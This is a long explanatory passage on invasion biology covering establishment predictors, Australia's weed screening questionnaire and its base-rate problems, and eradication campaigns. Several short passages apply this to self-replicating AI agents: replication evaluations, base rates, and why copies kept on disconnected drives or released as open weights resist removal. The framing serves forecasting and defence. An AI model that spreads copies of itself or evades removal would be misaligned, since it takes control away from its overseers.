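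Only three characteristics passed for establishment: how well the climate or habitat matched, whether the species had invaded elsewhere, and how many individuals arrived or were released. At least four independent data sets supported each one, within and across groups, and none contradicted it. Two of the three are not biological traits in the usual sense, since environmental match depends on the destination as well as the organism, and the number released depends on people. The other, invasion history, is a record of what the species has already done.

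Ordinary traits were much worse predictors. A wide native range predicted establishment in more than one group, but other data sets contradicted the link. According to Current Results' *What Makes a Successful Invader*, the review found that diet, body size, number of offspring and time to maturity consistently made no difference among birds, mammals and fishes. In plants, several reproductive traits were linked to abundance after establishment, but none of these links appeared in another group. Only environmental match was linked across groups to how widely an established species spread, and at most one data set in each group supported that link.

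Counting significant results is a blunt method because a small study can easily miss a real effect. The evidence for the three traits that passed is therefore stronger than the evidence against the many that failed, some of which may still matter. Among mammals introduced around the world, for example, species that produce more young have been more likely both to establish and to spread. Hayes and Barry also warned that related species share many traits, and that differences in release numbers and time since arrival could distort the comparisons.

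Reviews that cover so many kinds of organism are rare, as Heger (2015) noted, but later work on fishes mostly supports the finding on environmental match. Fisheries and Oceans Canada screened the live-fish trade, starting with 825 species that could live in fresh water. After it compared the climates where the fishes and their families live with Canada's, only 12 remained. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological similarity governs non-native fish establishment*, studied nearly 3,000 North American fish communities and found that establishment depended mainly on how similar a newcomer was to the native species. That similarity, like environmental match, depends on the place as well as the fish, so it can't be determined from the fish's traits alone.

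### Why success elsewhere predicts so well

No list of traits can fully substitute for evidence that a species has already established outside its native range. In the founder model's terms, such a species had a birth rate above its death rate in at least one new place. Those rates reflect everything that affected its survival there, including traits nobody thought to measure. This evidence is most relevant to places with similar conditions. Copp (2013), in *The Fish Invasiveness Screening Kit (FISK) for Non-Native Freshwater Fishes*, describes weed screening as based on the premise that a weed in one part of the world is more likely to be a weed in other places with a similar environment.

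An invented example shows how much one success can change a forecast. Suppose a fifth of all species are robust and establish in 70% of introductions, while the rest establish in 5%. Before a given species has been released anywhere, its chance of establishing is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 18%. If its first introduction succeeds, the probability that it is robust rises from 20% to 78%, and its chance of establishing in a second, similar place rises to 56%. If the first introduction fails, that chance drops to 10%.

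Past success is a strong predictor partly for reasons that have little to do with biology. Marchetti and colleagues measured it by the number of countries where a fish had established, and it was the only variable in all three of their main models. But a fish that anglers like will reach more countries, and people will also release it more often in the next one, so the researchers treated past success partly as a measure of human interest. They also suggested that people have altered rivers and lakes around the world in similar ways, so a fish that thrives in one reservoir will find familiar conditions in another. A success rate would separate a fish's ability from its popularity better than a count does, since establishing in nine countries out of ten means something different from establishing in nine out of a hundred, but calculating the rate requires a record of failed introductions,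 which seldom exists.

An organism that nobody has ever released has no invasion record to use as a predictor, and this gap is easily mistaken for evidence of safety. A scoring system that gives points for past invasions gives none to either a species that has failed everywhere or one that has never left its native range, although in the invented example the untried species is nearly twice as likely to establish. To deal with this, a US screening tool for water plants lets assessors use its default answers only for species that have been in global trade for at least 30 years, which is long enough for a lack of invasions to be informative. When Fisheries and Oceans Canada applied the tool, it assumed that its plants met this requirement.

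Moyle and Marchetti (2006) concluded in *Predicting Invasion Success* that, because invasions are hard to predict, governments should allow only introductions that have proved harmless. A new organism can meet that standard only if it is first released somewhere, which the rule is meant to prevent.

A newly trained AI model is in this position. Its replication test results resemble a list of traits, and they come from an environment the testers built. An older model's record may help if the two models are alike, but the silver carp shows the risk of applying a pattern to a species with a habit that earlier ones lacked. If thousands of people had run an open-weight model as an agent for years without any lasting population of copies appearing, that model would have a record closer to the plants' 30 years in trade, but its successor would start without one.

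## The Australian weed test: how accurate screening has been

Since 1997, Australia has used forecasts of this kind to decide which new plants people may import. Before then, quarantine officers checked each proposed import against a list of prohibited species. A government review in 1996 concluded that the list did too little to keep out new weeds, according to the Department of Agriculture's history of the policy. Officials now keep a new species out unless they have assessed it and found a low risk that it will become a weed.

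Australia screens plant imports with the Weed Risk Assessment, a questionnaire that Paul Pheloung developed in Western Australia and described with Williams and Halloy in a 1999 paper. New Zealand adopted it at about the same time, and researchers have since tried versions of it in other places, including Canada, Tanzania and Japan's Bonin Islands. On average, it has rejected about 90% of the invasive plants in these trials. But most of the plants it keeps out of Australia would probably never have become weeds.

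### How the questionnaire works

An assessor answers up to 49 questions about a plant's history, preferred climate and undesirable traits, and about how it reproduces, disperses and persists. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Workshop exercises and discussion* explains the scoring. A yes to a weedy trait, such as thorns or seeds that birds carry, usually adds one point, while a no subtracts a point or changes nothing. Most unanswered questions score zero.

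Some answers count for more than others. Water plants gain five points because they can choke rivers and lakes. Highly domesticated plants can lose three, since breeding tends to remove weedy traits. A plant that has been a weed elsewhere gains more points the better Australia's climate suits it. An assessor who has no computer analysis of the climate must assume the best possible match.

Officials accept a plant that scores below 1 and reject one that scores above 6. They keep out a plant that scores from 1 to 6 until they have enough information to decide. The Department of Agriculture's *Weed Risk Assessment system* still listed these cut-offs in February 2026.

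An assessment needs only ten answers, but leaving the rest blank does not seem to help an importer. In *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment*, a master's thesis re-examining the system, Smith (1999) found that accepted plants had more questions answered than rejected ones. A plant is accepted if it scores below 1, which mostly requires "no" answers, and an assessor needs information to answer no.

Miconia, a tree from the mountain forests of tropical America, reached Hawaii in 1961. By 1997 it grew on four of the islands and threatened much of the native life of their wet forests, according to *Status, ecology, and management of the invasive plant, Miconia calvescens* (1997). It gets a high score of 14 on Hawaii's version of the questionnaire, and Daehler and Ansari list the main reasons in *Objective assessment of invasive plant risks and impacts*. Miconia grows from sea level to 6,000 feet,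 tolerates shade, regrows after cutting, can fertilise itself and produces more than 1,000 seeds per square metre. Birds spread it, and so do people by accident. At the usual one point each, these traits add 7 points, and its record as a weed in Tahiti adds more.

Frangipani, a popular garden tree, scores −5. Its toxic sap adds to its score, but it grows poorly in shade, forms no thickets, needs a specialist pollinator and has no record as a pest elsewhere. The questionnaire clearly separates frangipani from miconia, but neither was a hard case. Miconia was already invading Hawaii before anyone scored it for the islands.

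### The first test, on plants already in Australia

Pheloung tested the questionnaire on 370 species already growing in Australia. He compared the scores with ratings from a panel of weed scientists, who had classed each species as a non-weed, a minor weed or a major weed. Smith calculated from the same data that the questionnaire rejected 70% of the weeds outright and accepted 54% of the harmless plants. Overall accuracy was 85% if the weeds it left undecided also count as successes, because they stay out of the country.

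That last figure depends heavily on the choice of species. Weeds made up 77% of the 370, so overall accuracy mostly measures success with weeds. Together, the 85% and the 54% imply that the system stopped about 94% of the weeds. If only 2% of the plants had been weeds, which is closer to what a border official probably sees, the same system would have judged only about 55% of the plants correctly, because it would have kept out 46% of the harmless ones.

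The ratings were also partly a matter of opinion. Published weed lists did not mention 134 of the species, but the panel considered half of those to be weeds. When Smith used the lists rather than the panel to decide which plants were harmless, the system accepted 40% of the harmless plants instead of 54%. Four of the five people who filled in the questionnaires had also sat on the panel, so the same opinions may have shaped both the predictions and the ratings used to check them.

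Another problem is that related plants share many traits. A third of Australia's noxious weeds are daisies or grasses, so a trait common in those families will look like a cause of weediness even if it has no effect. Treating every species as separate evidence, Smith found 18 questions whose answers clearly differed between weeds and harmless plants. After adjusting for family relationships, Smith found only two that separated them in all three of the large plant groups tested: whether people spread the plant by accident, and whether water carries its seeds. But weeds still had higher total scores than harmless plants in all three groups, though the difference was not clear among legumes, a family that Australian farmers often want to import for pasture.

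### Results in other regions

Researchers could check whether the system had simply been tuned to Australia's existing weeds by testing it elsewhere. Daehler and colleagues adapted it for Hawaii and published their results in 2004. According to Daehler and Ansari's summary, the Hawaiian version missed about 5% of major pests, misjudged about 20% of harmless plants and left about 15% of species undecided.

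In *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*, Gordon and colleagues (2008) compared tests of the system from several regions, including islands and continents, and both tropical and temperate climates. They found that on average it rejected 90% of major invaders and accepted 70% of non-invaders. The other 30% of non-invaders presumably includes undecided plants as well as rejected ones. A short second round of questions reduced the undecided share of all species from 27% to 10%.

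This consistency is good evidence that the score reflects something real about invasive plants, but weaker evidence of how the system would perform on plants nobody has yet grown in a region, because the tests share several weaknesses. Lonsdale (2010, *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*) points out that test lists often contain unnatural proportions of extreme pests and obvious non-pests. For example, the harmless plants chosen for a newer American screening tool were species that Californians had grown for at least 30 years without any record of escape (*The Development of a Plant Risk Evaluation (PRE) Tool*). This is a sensible way to find truly harmless plants, but it leaves out the doubtful cases, where importers most need an answer.

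Lonsdale lists other problems. Researchers sometimes drop species with too little published information, although a border official can't. They may also measure a plant's vigour or seed production where it has already invaded, free of its native pests and diseases, when a real assessment would have to use data from its native range. And a plant that counts as harmless today may still become invasive, since some species take centuries to do so.

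A Florida team found in *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system* that the tests also differed in the standard of evidence researchers required before answering a question and in the proportion of weeds among the plants tested.

### Why most of the flagged plants would be harmless

As with the Great Lakes fishes, the share of positive predictions that are right depends on the base rate. Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune raised this objection to the weed test in 1999. Suppose that people apply to import 1,000 new plants, of which 20 (2%) would become weeds. A test that catches 90% of weeds stops 18 of them. If it also flags 10% of harmless plants, it stops 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 plants it flags, or about 16%, would have become weeds.

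In general, if r is the base rate, s the share of weeds the test catches and f the share of harmless plants it wrongly flags, then:

positive predictive value = s × r / [s × r + f × (1 − r)]

The table keeps the test the same (s = 90%, f = 10%) and changes only the base rate:

| Share of all candidates that would become weeds | Share of flagged plants that would become weeds | Share of passed plants that would become weeds |
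|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 75% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 77% (as in Pheloung's 370 species) | 97% | 27% |

With the mix of species in the original test, nearly every flag would be right, but at a base rate of 2%, about five in six would be wrong. Lonsdale thinks this is why some ecologists called it futile to predict invasions while others reported impressive accuracy, and that both were correct because they were talking about different quantities.

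When weeds are rare, reducing false alarms raises a test's positive predictive value far more than catching the last few weeds does. At a 2% base rate, a test that caught every weed but still flagged 10% of harmless plants would have a positive predictive value of 17%, hardly better than before. A test that caught 90% of weeds but flagged only 1% of harmless plants would have a value of 65%.

The real system's false-alarm rate seems to be higher than the 10% in this example, since Australia also keeps out plants that the test leaves undecided. If 30% of harmless plants are not accepted, as in Gordon's average, and the base rate is 2%, only about 6% of the plants kept out would have become weeds.

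Decisions at the border give a rough check on the test's accuracy. Pheloung reports in *Use of the weed risk assessment tool in Australia's approach to pest risk analysis* that officials assessed close to 1,000 proposals between 1997 and 2003. They rejected 30%, accepted 46% and left 23% undecided. If 2% of those plants would have become weeds, that is about 20 species. Even if officials rejected all 20, at least 93% of the roughly 300 rejections were false alarms. Importers may propose weedier plants than average, but at least 15% of the proposed plants would have to be potential weeds for half of the rejections to be correct.

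### Where base rates come from

The best-known estimate is the tens rule, which Williamson and Fitter set out in 1996. Under this rule, about 10% of imported species appear in the wild, about 10% of those become established, and about 10% of established species become pests. Overall, about one imported species in a thousand would become a pest.

In this rule, "about 10%" means anything from 5% to 20% at each of the three steps, so the share of species that become pests could range from one in 8,000 to one in 125. For the plants that Australia screens, Smith preferred a base rate between 2% and 5.6%, partly because people look after the plants they import on purpose, which helps the plants establish.

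Australia's totals fit only the last step of the rule. Pheloung gives about 30,000 plant species introduced on purpose, 2,700 established and 300 that became serious weeds. About 11% of the established species became serious weeds, close to the rule's 10%. But 9% of the introduced species established, whereas the rule's two steps of 10% each would give 1%. Overall, 1% of the introduced species became serious weeds, ten times the rule's 0.1%. The established plants may, however, include some that arrived by accident.

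The answer also depends on what counts as a weed. At least 1,000 tropical and subtropical grasses have entered Australia, and 155 have established. *Are High-Impact Species Predictable* identifies 21 of them as high-impact species, or about 2% of those imported. An earlier study with a broader definition counted 64 major weeds, which would make the base rate about 6%. The test in the table has a positive predictive value of 16% at the 2% base rate, but it would be 36% at the 6% rate.

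The tens rule is far too low for vertebrates. Jeschke and Strayer (2005) found that about half of the fishes, birds and mammals that people had introduced between Europe and North America established, and about half of those spread. At those rates, a quarter of introduced species would become invasive, and so would three-quarters of the species flagged by the same test. Failed introductions that were never recorded may inflate these rates, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap between vertebrates and plants.

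Nobody has a comparable count of releases and outcomes for self-replicating AI agents. If AI agents had the plants' base rate, a positive result on a replication evaluation would usually be a false alarm, whereas at the vertebrates' base rate it would usually be correct. A developer cannot tell from the test result alone which base rate is closer to the truth.

### The cost of false alarms and of misses

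Acting on a test's warnings can make sense even when most of them are false. People evacuate buildings for fire alarms that are mostly false, because leaving is a minor inconvenience and staying in a fire could kill them. Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune used decision theory, the study of choices under uncertainty, to ask when officials should ignore a prediction that a plant will become a weed. The answer depends on how much harm an average weed does compared with the benefit of an average harmless plant.

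In the example of 1,000 plants, following the test keeps out 18 weeds and 98 harmless plants. Rejecting the plants it flags is therefore worthwhile if one weed does more harm than about 5.4 harmless plants do good (98 divided by 18). The 884 plants that pass include 2 weeds and 882 harmless plants, so banning those as well would be worthwhile only if one weed did more harm than 441 harmless plants did good. Between those two ratios, following the test is better than either admitting everything or banning everything.

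Weeds probably do enough damage to fall within that range. In the late 1990s, weed control cost Australian agriculture more than 3.3 billion Australian dollars a year, according to Smith. That is roughly 11 million dollars a year for each of about 300 serious weeds. On this crude average, keeping out the flagged plants would pay unless the typical harmless plant among them was worth more than about 2 million dollars a year.

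Many imports are worth far less than that. Lonsdale had earlier traced 463 grasses and legumes brought to northern Australia as possible pasture plants. Smith reports that 13% of them became weeds and 96% served no useful purpose. Wrongly rejecting a plant that would have been useless anyway does little harm. Lonsdale suggested reversing the policy and admitting only plants that seem likely to be useful, since usefulness might be easier to predict than weediness.

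The Department of Agriculture cites a fuller economic analysis, published by Keller, Lodge and Finnoff in 2007, as evidence that the system produced considerable net benefits within a decade of its introduction. This is the strongest reply to the base-rate objection, because the country can gain from screening even if there are many false alarms. Some people can still end up worse off. A nursery that cannot sell a harmless plant bears the cost of a false alarm, while farmers and taxpayers bear much of the cost of a missed weed.

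Officials are not allowed to make this trade-off for individual plants. The Department of Agriculture's *Weed risk assessments frequently asked questions* explains that Australia's international obligations prevent an assessment from taking economic benefits into account. A promising crop and a garden novelty with the same score therefore get the same decision, and the balance between false alarms and misses depends entirely on the cut-off scores.

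### Hulme's critique

The economic case assumes that the score helps predict harm. Hulme (2012) questioned this in *Weed risk assessment*, a review of statistical models, scoring systems and expert judgement. Hulme argued that assessors rarely state how uncertain their assessments are, that the assessments do not carry over well from one geographic scale to another, and that assessors' own priorities can bias the answers. The Australian system, for instance, rejects a plant whether it scores 7 or 25, without giving a probability that it will become a weed.

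Harm is also difficult to measure, so researchers often measure how widely a plant has spread instead. The two may be unrelated, according to slides on the European Food Safety Authority's website that draw on Hulme's review. The slides compare the annual cost of invasive species in Great Britain with the area each species occupies.

*Are High-Impact Species Predictable* found that the 21 high-impact grasses in Australia resembled the other established grasses in most respects, although they spread faster and more often grew in wet places. Its models predicted reasonably well overall but did worse when the aim was to avoid missing high-impact species, which border officials most want to stop. This is unsurprising, since the models had only 21 such species to learn from.

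Asking more questions may not help much. Smith found ten sets of questions that assessors tended to answer the same way, so the score can count one underlying trait two or three times. Lonsdale cites later work by Caley and Kuhnert in which a much shorter list of questions was almost as accurate. Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung found that uncertainty about the base rate led directly to uncertainty in the predicted chance that a plant would become a weed.

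The questionnaire still has some value. In the earlier example, at a 2% base rate, a flagged plant is almost 70 times as likely to become a weed as one that passes. Hulme's objections cast more doubt on the size of that difference, and on how much harm screening prevents, than on whether the difference exists.

### Errors that nobody can see

Border screening should in principle be the best test of the system, because officials make each prediction before anyone knows the outcome. But they keep out the plants that score badly, so nobody finds out which of those would have been harmless, and a false alarm looks the same as a correct rejection. Medical researchers call this verification bias, meaning that a test's result determines whether anyone checks it.

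The admitted plants alone cannot show whether the test works either, unless the base rate is known from another source. In the example with 1,000 plants and a 2% base rate, the test admits 884 plants, and two of them become weeds. A worthless test that rejected 116 plants at random would also admit 884, and about two of those would become weeds if the base rate were 0.23%, which Smith cites as one estimate for Australia.

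Such small numbers also make the visible errors, the weeds that were accepted, hard to count. Officials accepted about 460 species between 1997 and 2003. If the base rate was 2% and the system missed a tenth of the weeds, only about two of the 1,000 proposed plants would have slipped through, and either might take decades to become a problem. *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation* (Weber, Panetta and colleagues, 2009) reviewed the system's decisions over a slightly longer period, but the rejected imports had no later behaviour in Australia to compare with the decision.

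This is why researchers test the system on plants that arrived before screening began, despite the weaknesses of such tests. Lonsdale describes a better test, in which researchers would start with a large group of arriving species, establish which became weeds, and draw random samples of the weeds and the non-weeds. Different people would then score the samples, using a questionnaire built from other species.

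Outcomes can also be observed where predictions do not stop anyone from planting, as in Hawaii, where the ratings have no legal force. *Hawaii-Pacific Weed Risk Assessment* (Chimera and Clifford, 2012) reports that assessors there had rated 1,278 species by 2012, 41% of them as high-risk. People could still legally import more than 99% of the world's plants. Daehler and Ansari describe an early field check of 69 high-risk species already in Hawaii, which classed 43 of them (62%) as documented invaders.

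That is far above 16%, but the comparison makes the test look better than it is. The assessed plants were not a random sample of new imports, and some probably came to the assessors' attention because they were already causing trouble. The remaining 26 may include slow invaders as well as false alarms.

AI developers who withhold a model because it does well on replication evaluations face the same problem, since they never learn whether its copies would have persisted. Open-weight models are more like Hawaii's plants, because people will run them whatever the evaluations found. If developers published a forecast with each release, others could later check those forecasts, including any that a model was dangerous.

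## Eradication campaigns: which invaders could be removed

When screening misses an invader, or nobody has the power to keep it out, people can still try to remove it. Biologists have compiled the results of more than 2,000 attempts, most of them against insects or against mammals on islands. The outcome seems to have depended more on how much ground the invader covered, how easily people could find it and whether more could arrive than on how fast it bred.

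### One seaweed in two places

*Caulerpa taxifolia* is a tropical aquarium seaweed that can regrow from a tiny broken piece. Around 1984 it escaped from the Oceanographic Museum of Monaco into the Mediterranean, and nobody removed it while it was small. According to California Water Boards' *Killer Algae*, a patch of about one square metre had grown to more than a hectare by 1989, and the seaweed later covered many thousands of hectares. By October 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Battle to Stop Spread of Exotic Seaweed*, it had ruined recreational diving over a large area and harmed tourism. A biologist told the paper that the Mediterranean would probably never be rid of it.

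On 12 June 2000, divers surveying eelgrass for a power plant found the same strain in Agua Hedionda Lagoon, north of San Diego. It covered about 1,000 square metres of the 150-hectare lagoon. Crews started work 17 days later, sealing the seaweed under plastic sheets and killing it with chlorine. They soon had to treat a second infestation, in two small basins at Huntington Harbour, near Los Angeles. Divers found no new plants in the lagoon after September 2002 or in the harbour after November 2002. In July 2006, officials announced the eradication in *Caulerpa Taxifolia Eradication* (2006), a news release on the California Invasive Plant Council's website. The campaign cost US$7.6 million, according to *Species Regional Summary*, an entry in NEMESIS, a database of introduced marine species.

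The Mediterranean figures give a rough idea of how much time California had. The Monaco patch grew from one square metre to one hectare in five years, or about 6.3-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached 1,000 square metres in a little under four years, so the Californians found their seaweed when it was about as large as the Monaco patch had been in 1987 or 1988.

They were also unusually well prepared. The damage in Europe had already led the US government to list the species as a noxious weed in 1999. *California's reaction to Caulerpa taxifolia* (Anderson, 2005) describes how a regional water official treated the discovery as an oil spill, which released emergency money almost at once. The divers who started the treatment were already working in the lagoon.

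Two cases cannot show that speed made the difference, especially since the Californian sites were sheltered and nearly enclosed, while the Monaco patch was on an open coast. According to NEMESIS, extensive spread along California's open coast is also unlikely, so the campaign may have prevented much less damage than the Mediterranean invasion suggests. Its success was still uncertain partway through, when six members of an 11-scientist review panel put the chance of eradication below 50% and the other five put it at around 80%.

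### What eradication requires

In 1995 Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien, of Australia's Bureau of Resource Sciences, published criteria for deciding whether to attempt an eradication. They explain the criteria in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, a companion study that appeared online in 2020. Three conditions are essential: animals must be removed faster than the population grows at every density, no new animals can arrive, and every animal that can breed must be at risk of removal. It also helps greatly if people can detect the animals when few remain. Two further criteria are whether eradication is worth the money and whether the public will accept it.

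In the founder model, if hunters remove animals at a rate c, the death rate rises from d to d + c, and the reproduction number falls to b/(d + c). The population shrinks only if c is greater than b − d, its growth rate without hunting. After a cull, Australia's feral goats can increase by 75% a year, so hunters must kill 43% of them (0.75 divided by 1.75) every year to keep the number steady. For feral horses, which increase by 20% a year, the share is 17%.

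Keeping up that rate becomes harder as the animals become scarce. Eradicating goats from Raoul Island, in New Zealand, took 12 years. Survivors learned to avoid the hunters and their dogs. The vegetation grew back, which gave the goats more cover and food, and their birth rate doubled. The last goat took 1,000 hunter-days to find and kill, on an island of only 29 square kilometres. Stopping early would have wasted most of the effort, because a herd that grows 75% a year recovers from losing 99% of its animals in about eight years.

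New arrivals can undo even a complete removal. By the mid-1980s, California had recorded 27 successful insect eradications, but 15 were of the same species, the oriental fruit fly. In an Australian nature reserve, wildlife officers spent 18,000 dollars baiting foxes and believed they had removed every resident. Keeping out foxes from the surrounding farmland then cost about 16,000 dollars a year. Bomford and O'Brien point out that having to keep new arrivals out removes the main attraction of eradication, which is that the spending stops.

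The third condition fails if some individuals avoid every method in use. On New Zealand's Kapiti Island, rangers had to combine traps, poison and trained dogs to reach all the possums. Australian officials used a less selective method in 1999, when they found a foreign mussel in a marina in Darwin. Within nine days they had closed off the marina and poured in 160 tonnes of bleach and 54 tonnes of copper sulphate, which killed everything living in it.

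Detection matters most at the end, when people must decide whether a search that finds nothing means the invader is gone. In California, organisers hid plastic seaweed in the lagoon to test the divers, who found between 30% and 80% of it on a single pass, depending mainly on how clear the water was. If each pass has an independent 80% chance of finding a given plant, two passes will miss it 4% of the time. At 30%, it takes nine passes to do as well. Real passes are not independent, since a plant hidden under eelgrass may stay hidden, so even nine may be too few. This was a good reason to wait more than three years after finding the last plant before declaring the seaweed eradicated.

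Scaffold-only AI agents should be easier to detect at low numbers, because a model provider that can recognise their requests can find the last copy about as easily as the first. Weight-carrying copies are more like the goats of Raoul Island, which became harder to find as their numbers fell. Defenders can't reach a copy saved on a disconnected drive until someone starts it, and people who clean up infected computers have the same difficulty with machines that are switched off. If the model is open-weight, anyone who has downloaded it can also release it again. Strict eradication, with no source of return, is then impossible, and defenders can only carry out repeated control, similar to the yearly fox baiting.

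### How often campaigns succeed

Until about 2010, most reviews of eradication drew their lessons from selected cases. Several groups have since compiled large databases and tested those lessons statistically. *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (Pluess, Cannon and colleagues, 2012) covers 136 campaigns against plants, plant diseases, insects and other invertebrates. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) expands that collection to 173. *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin, Kean and colleagues, 2014) covers programs against insects and their relatives in 91 countries. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) compiles attempts to clear mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians from 998 islands.

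| Study | Targets | Attempts | Attempts counted in the rate | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluess and colleagues, first data set | Plants, plant diseases, invertebrates | 136 | 136 | 66 | 49% |
| Pluess and colleagues, expanded data set | Plants, plant diseases, invertebrates | 173 | 173 | 88 | 51% |
| Tobin and colleagues | Insects and other arthropods | 672 | 505 | 395 | 78% |
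| Spatz and colleagues | Vertebrates on islands | 1,550 | 1,227 | 1,081 | 88% |

The rates are not directly comparable. Pluess and colleagues counted unfinished campaigns as failures, while the 78% for insects leaves out 167 programmes that were still running or had an unknown outcome. Counting all of those as failures would lower the insect rate to 59%. The island rate of 88% excludes 167 attempts in which the animals later came back, 135 of them involving rats. If the aim is an island that stays clear, those attempts also failed, and the rate falls to 78%.

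Missing failures probably inflate all these figures, as they do for bird introductions. Tobin and colleagues say that their data almost certainly have a bias towards reporting successes. People are also more likely to attempt an eradication when the odds look good. An 88% success rate on islands therefore does not mean that people could remove 88% of the vertebrates that have invaded islands. By contrast, when Bomford and O'Brien wrote, nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from any continent.

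Weeds are hard to eradicate once they cover a large area. Rejmánek and Pitcairn (2002) found that campaigns in California usually eradicated infestations smaller than one hectare, but only a quarter to a third of attempts succeeded on those between one and 1,000 hectares. They thought success was unlikely above 1,000 hectares with the money governments normally provide, because costs rose so steeply. Campaigns against small infestations can also fail. In the Galápagos Islands, only four of 30 projects against plants of limited distribution succeeded.

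### What predicted success

Pluess and colleagues first tested four factors that experts had long considered crucial: a fast response, a small infestation, good knowledge of the species, and an island location. Only the size of the infestation clearly mattered. Still, 32% of the campaigns covering a whole country or US state succeeded.

The lack of an effect of speed is surprising after the Californian case, but the test was weak. Authorities had started within a year in 74% of the campaigns, which left few slow ones for comparison. If a species' arrival date was unknown, the researchers counted from its discovery, so a campaign that began a month after the discovery of a 20-year-old infestation would count as fast.

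Speed did matter in their expanded data set, which they analysed with classification trees like those that biologists used for the Great Lakes fishes. Success was likely when a campaign began within about four years of the species' arrival or discovery, and unlikely after that. Size was still important:

| Infested area | Start of campaign | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4,905 hectares | Any time | 67% |
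| Above 4,905 hectares | Within 11 months | 47% |
| Above 4,905 hectares | Later | 15% |

The computer set these cut-offs to fit the data, and 73 of the 173 campaigns had no figure for area, so 4,905 hectares is not a natural limit. On campaigns not used to build it, the tree correctly identified 67% of the successes and 65% of the failures, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

Campaigns in greenhouses succeeded more often than in any other setting, at 92%. A greenhouse has walls, a single owner who wants to save the crop, and no areas that inspectors can't reach, so it comes close to meeting all of Bomford and O'Brien's conditions. Banning the movement of plants and equipment that might carry the pest also helped. Campaigns with such bans succeeded almost 90% of the time when the infestation was below the size cut-off.

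Pluess and colleagues concluded that a species' characteristics had little effect on whether it could be eradicated. But they tested only a few characteristics, such as whether the species was a plant, an animal or a microbe and whether people could identify it by eye. They could not compare growth rates or body sizes across organisms as different as viruses and trees. Their result therefore gives little evidence about whether some insects are harder to remove than others.

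Tobin and colleagues could test this because they compared only insects and their relatives. The odds of eradication were about eight times higher for species that are easy to detect, usually because they come to traps baited with their own scent. The odds for wood-boring insects, which spend much of their lives hidden inside trees, were about one-fifteenth of those for insects that feed on leaves or fruit. But the number of generations a species has each year, its typical rate of spread, and whether it moves under its own power did not help predict the outcome.

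Area mattered for insects too, but surprisingly little. Each tenfold increase in the infested area divided the odds of success by about 1.3 (plausible range 1.1 to 1.5). At 1.3, it would take eight tenfold increases to lower the odds as much as a species being hard to detect. The width of the range makes this comparison rough, but it suggests that a good trap can make up for starting late. Poor detection also lowers the odds indirectly, because hidden species tend to spread further before anyone notices them.

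In the insect study, climate did not predict success, but the climate already suited the pest in 95% of the programmes with data, so there were few unsuitable climates to compare. Successful programmes also did not cost more than failed ones after the researchers adjusted for area. Higher spending may still help, because agencies may spend more on the hardest cases, which would hide the benefit. Adequate cost figures also existed for only 141 programmes. Area had the most influence on cost, and an infestation ten times larger cost about 2.6 times as much.

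Fast breeding has not prevented the eradication of mammals either. Britain eradicated the muskrat and the coypu, two large rodents that breed quickly but seldom move far. It failed to eradicate the mink, which breeds much more slowly but travels much further. Spatz and colleagues report that eradication attempts on islands succeeded in 96% of cases against stoats, weasels, mink and mongooses, 88% against rats and 73% against mice. They also found a somewhat lower success rate, 82%, on inhabited islands.

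Many of the traits that help a species establish or spread are therefore poor guides to whether people can remove it. Similarly, testing how fast an AI agent copies itself would miss much of what determines whether it survives attempts to remove it. It would also help to know how much its activity stands out from ordinary traffic and how many separate organisations would have to act to shut down every copy.

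### Letting small populations die out

A campaign may not have to kill every individual if the species has a strong Allee effect, meaning that its population shrinks on its own once it falls below a threshold. *Population Ecology of Insect Invasions and Their Management* (Liebhold and Tobin, 2008) describes two ways to exploit this. A campaign can reduce the population below the threshold, or raise the threshold above the current population.

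Suppose an insect population of 10,000 has a threshold of 200, below which it tends to shrink. A campaign that kills 99% of the insects leaves 100, and those will probably die out because too few find mates. Without this Allee effect, the same 100 insects would start to recover at once. A campaign could instead fill the air with the female's scent so that males can't find real females. If this raises the threshold to 20,000, the original 10,000 insects are already too few.

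Methods of this kind may explain some of the best results against insects. Programmes against flies often release sterile males, and those against moths often use artificial scent. About 87% of fly programmes and 86% of moth programmes succeeded, compared with 59% of beetle programmes, in which crews more often had to cut down or destroy the host plants. The three groups also differ in other ways, including how easily people can trap them, so the methods may not fully explain the difference in success.

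The European spruce bark beetle shows how strong the effect can be. US port inspectors intercepted it 286 times between 1985 and 2001, and North America has plenty of suitable trees, but the beetle has never established there. Liebhold and Tobin attribute this to its need to attack in large groups, since a living tree can fight off a few beetles.

But relying on an Allee effect is risky without evidence that the species has one. Pluess and colleagues mention unpublished work suggesting that strong Allee effects are rare in many groups of animals. Bomford and O'Brien note that the minimum viable population size is unknown for most pests, and that a population can sometimes recover from a single fertile pair. *Caulerpa taxifolia* needs no mate, so the Californian divers had to look for fragments a centimetre long.

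The same is true of self-copying software whose copies work independently. Reducing a million copies to a hundred does not lower the reproduction number of those that remain. If the copies relied on one another, cutting the links between them could have the same effect as the artificial scent.

### Long lags and sudden collapses

Some introduced species remain rare for years or decades before they spread. Others become abundant and then nearly vanish without any campaign against them. Both patterns can make a forecast look right or wrong regardless of its quality.

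A lag does not always need a special explanation. At the rate of growth seen off Monaco, a patch of one square metre takes five years to reach a hectare. If nobody notices the seaweed until then, it will seem to have done nothing for five years and then spread suddenly, although it grew by the same factor every year. A program that doubled every month from a single copy would follow the same pattern, with about 1,000 copies after ten months and about a million after twenty.

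In other cases the growth rate does change. An Allee effect can hold a population back until more individuals arrive, as Drake and Lodge suggested. The species may also evolve to suit its new home, a possibility the anthropologist John Hawks discusses in *Why do some invasive species start to succeed only after a delay?*. Or the surroundings may change, triggering an outbreak in an established but scarce population, which ecologists call a sleeper. This happened with the spiny water flea, a small predatory crustacean, in Lake Mendota, Wisconsin.

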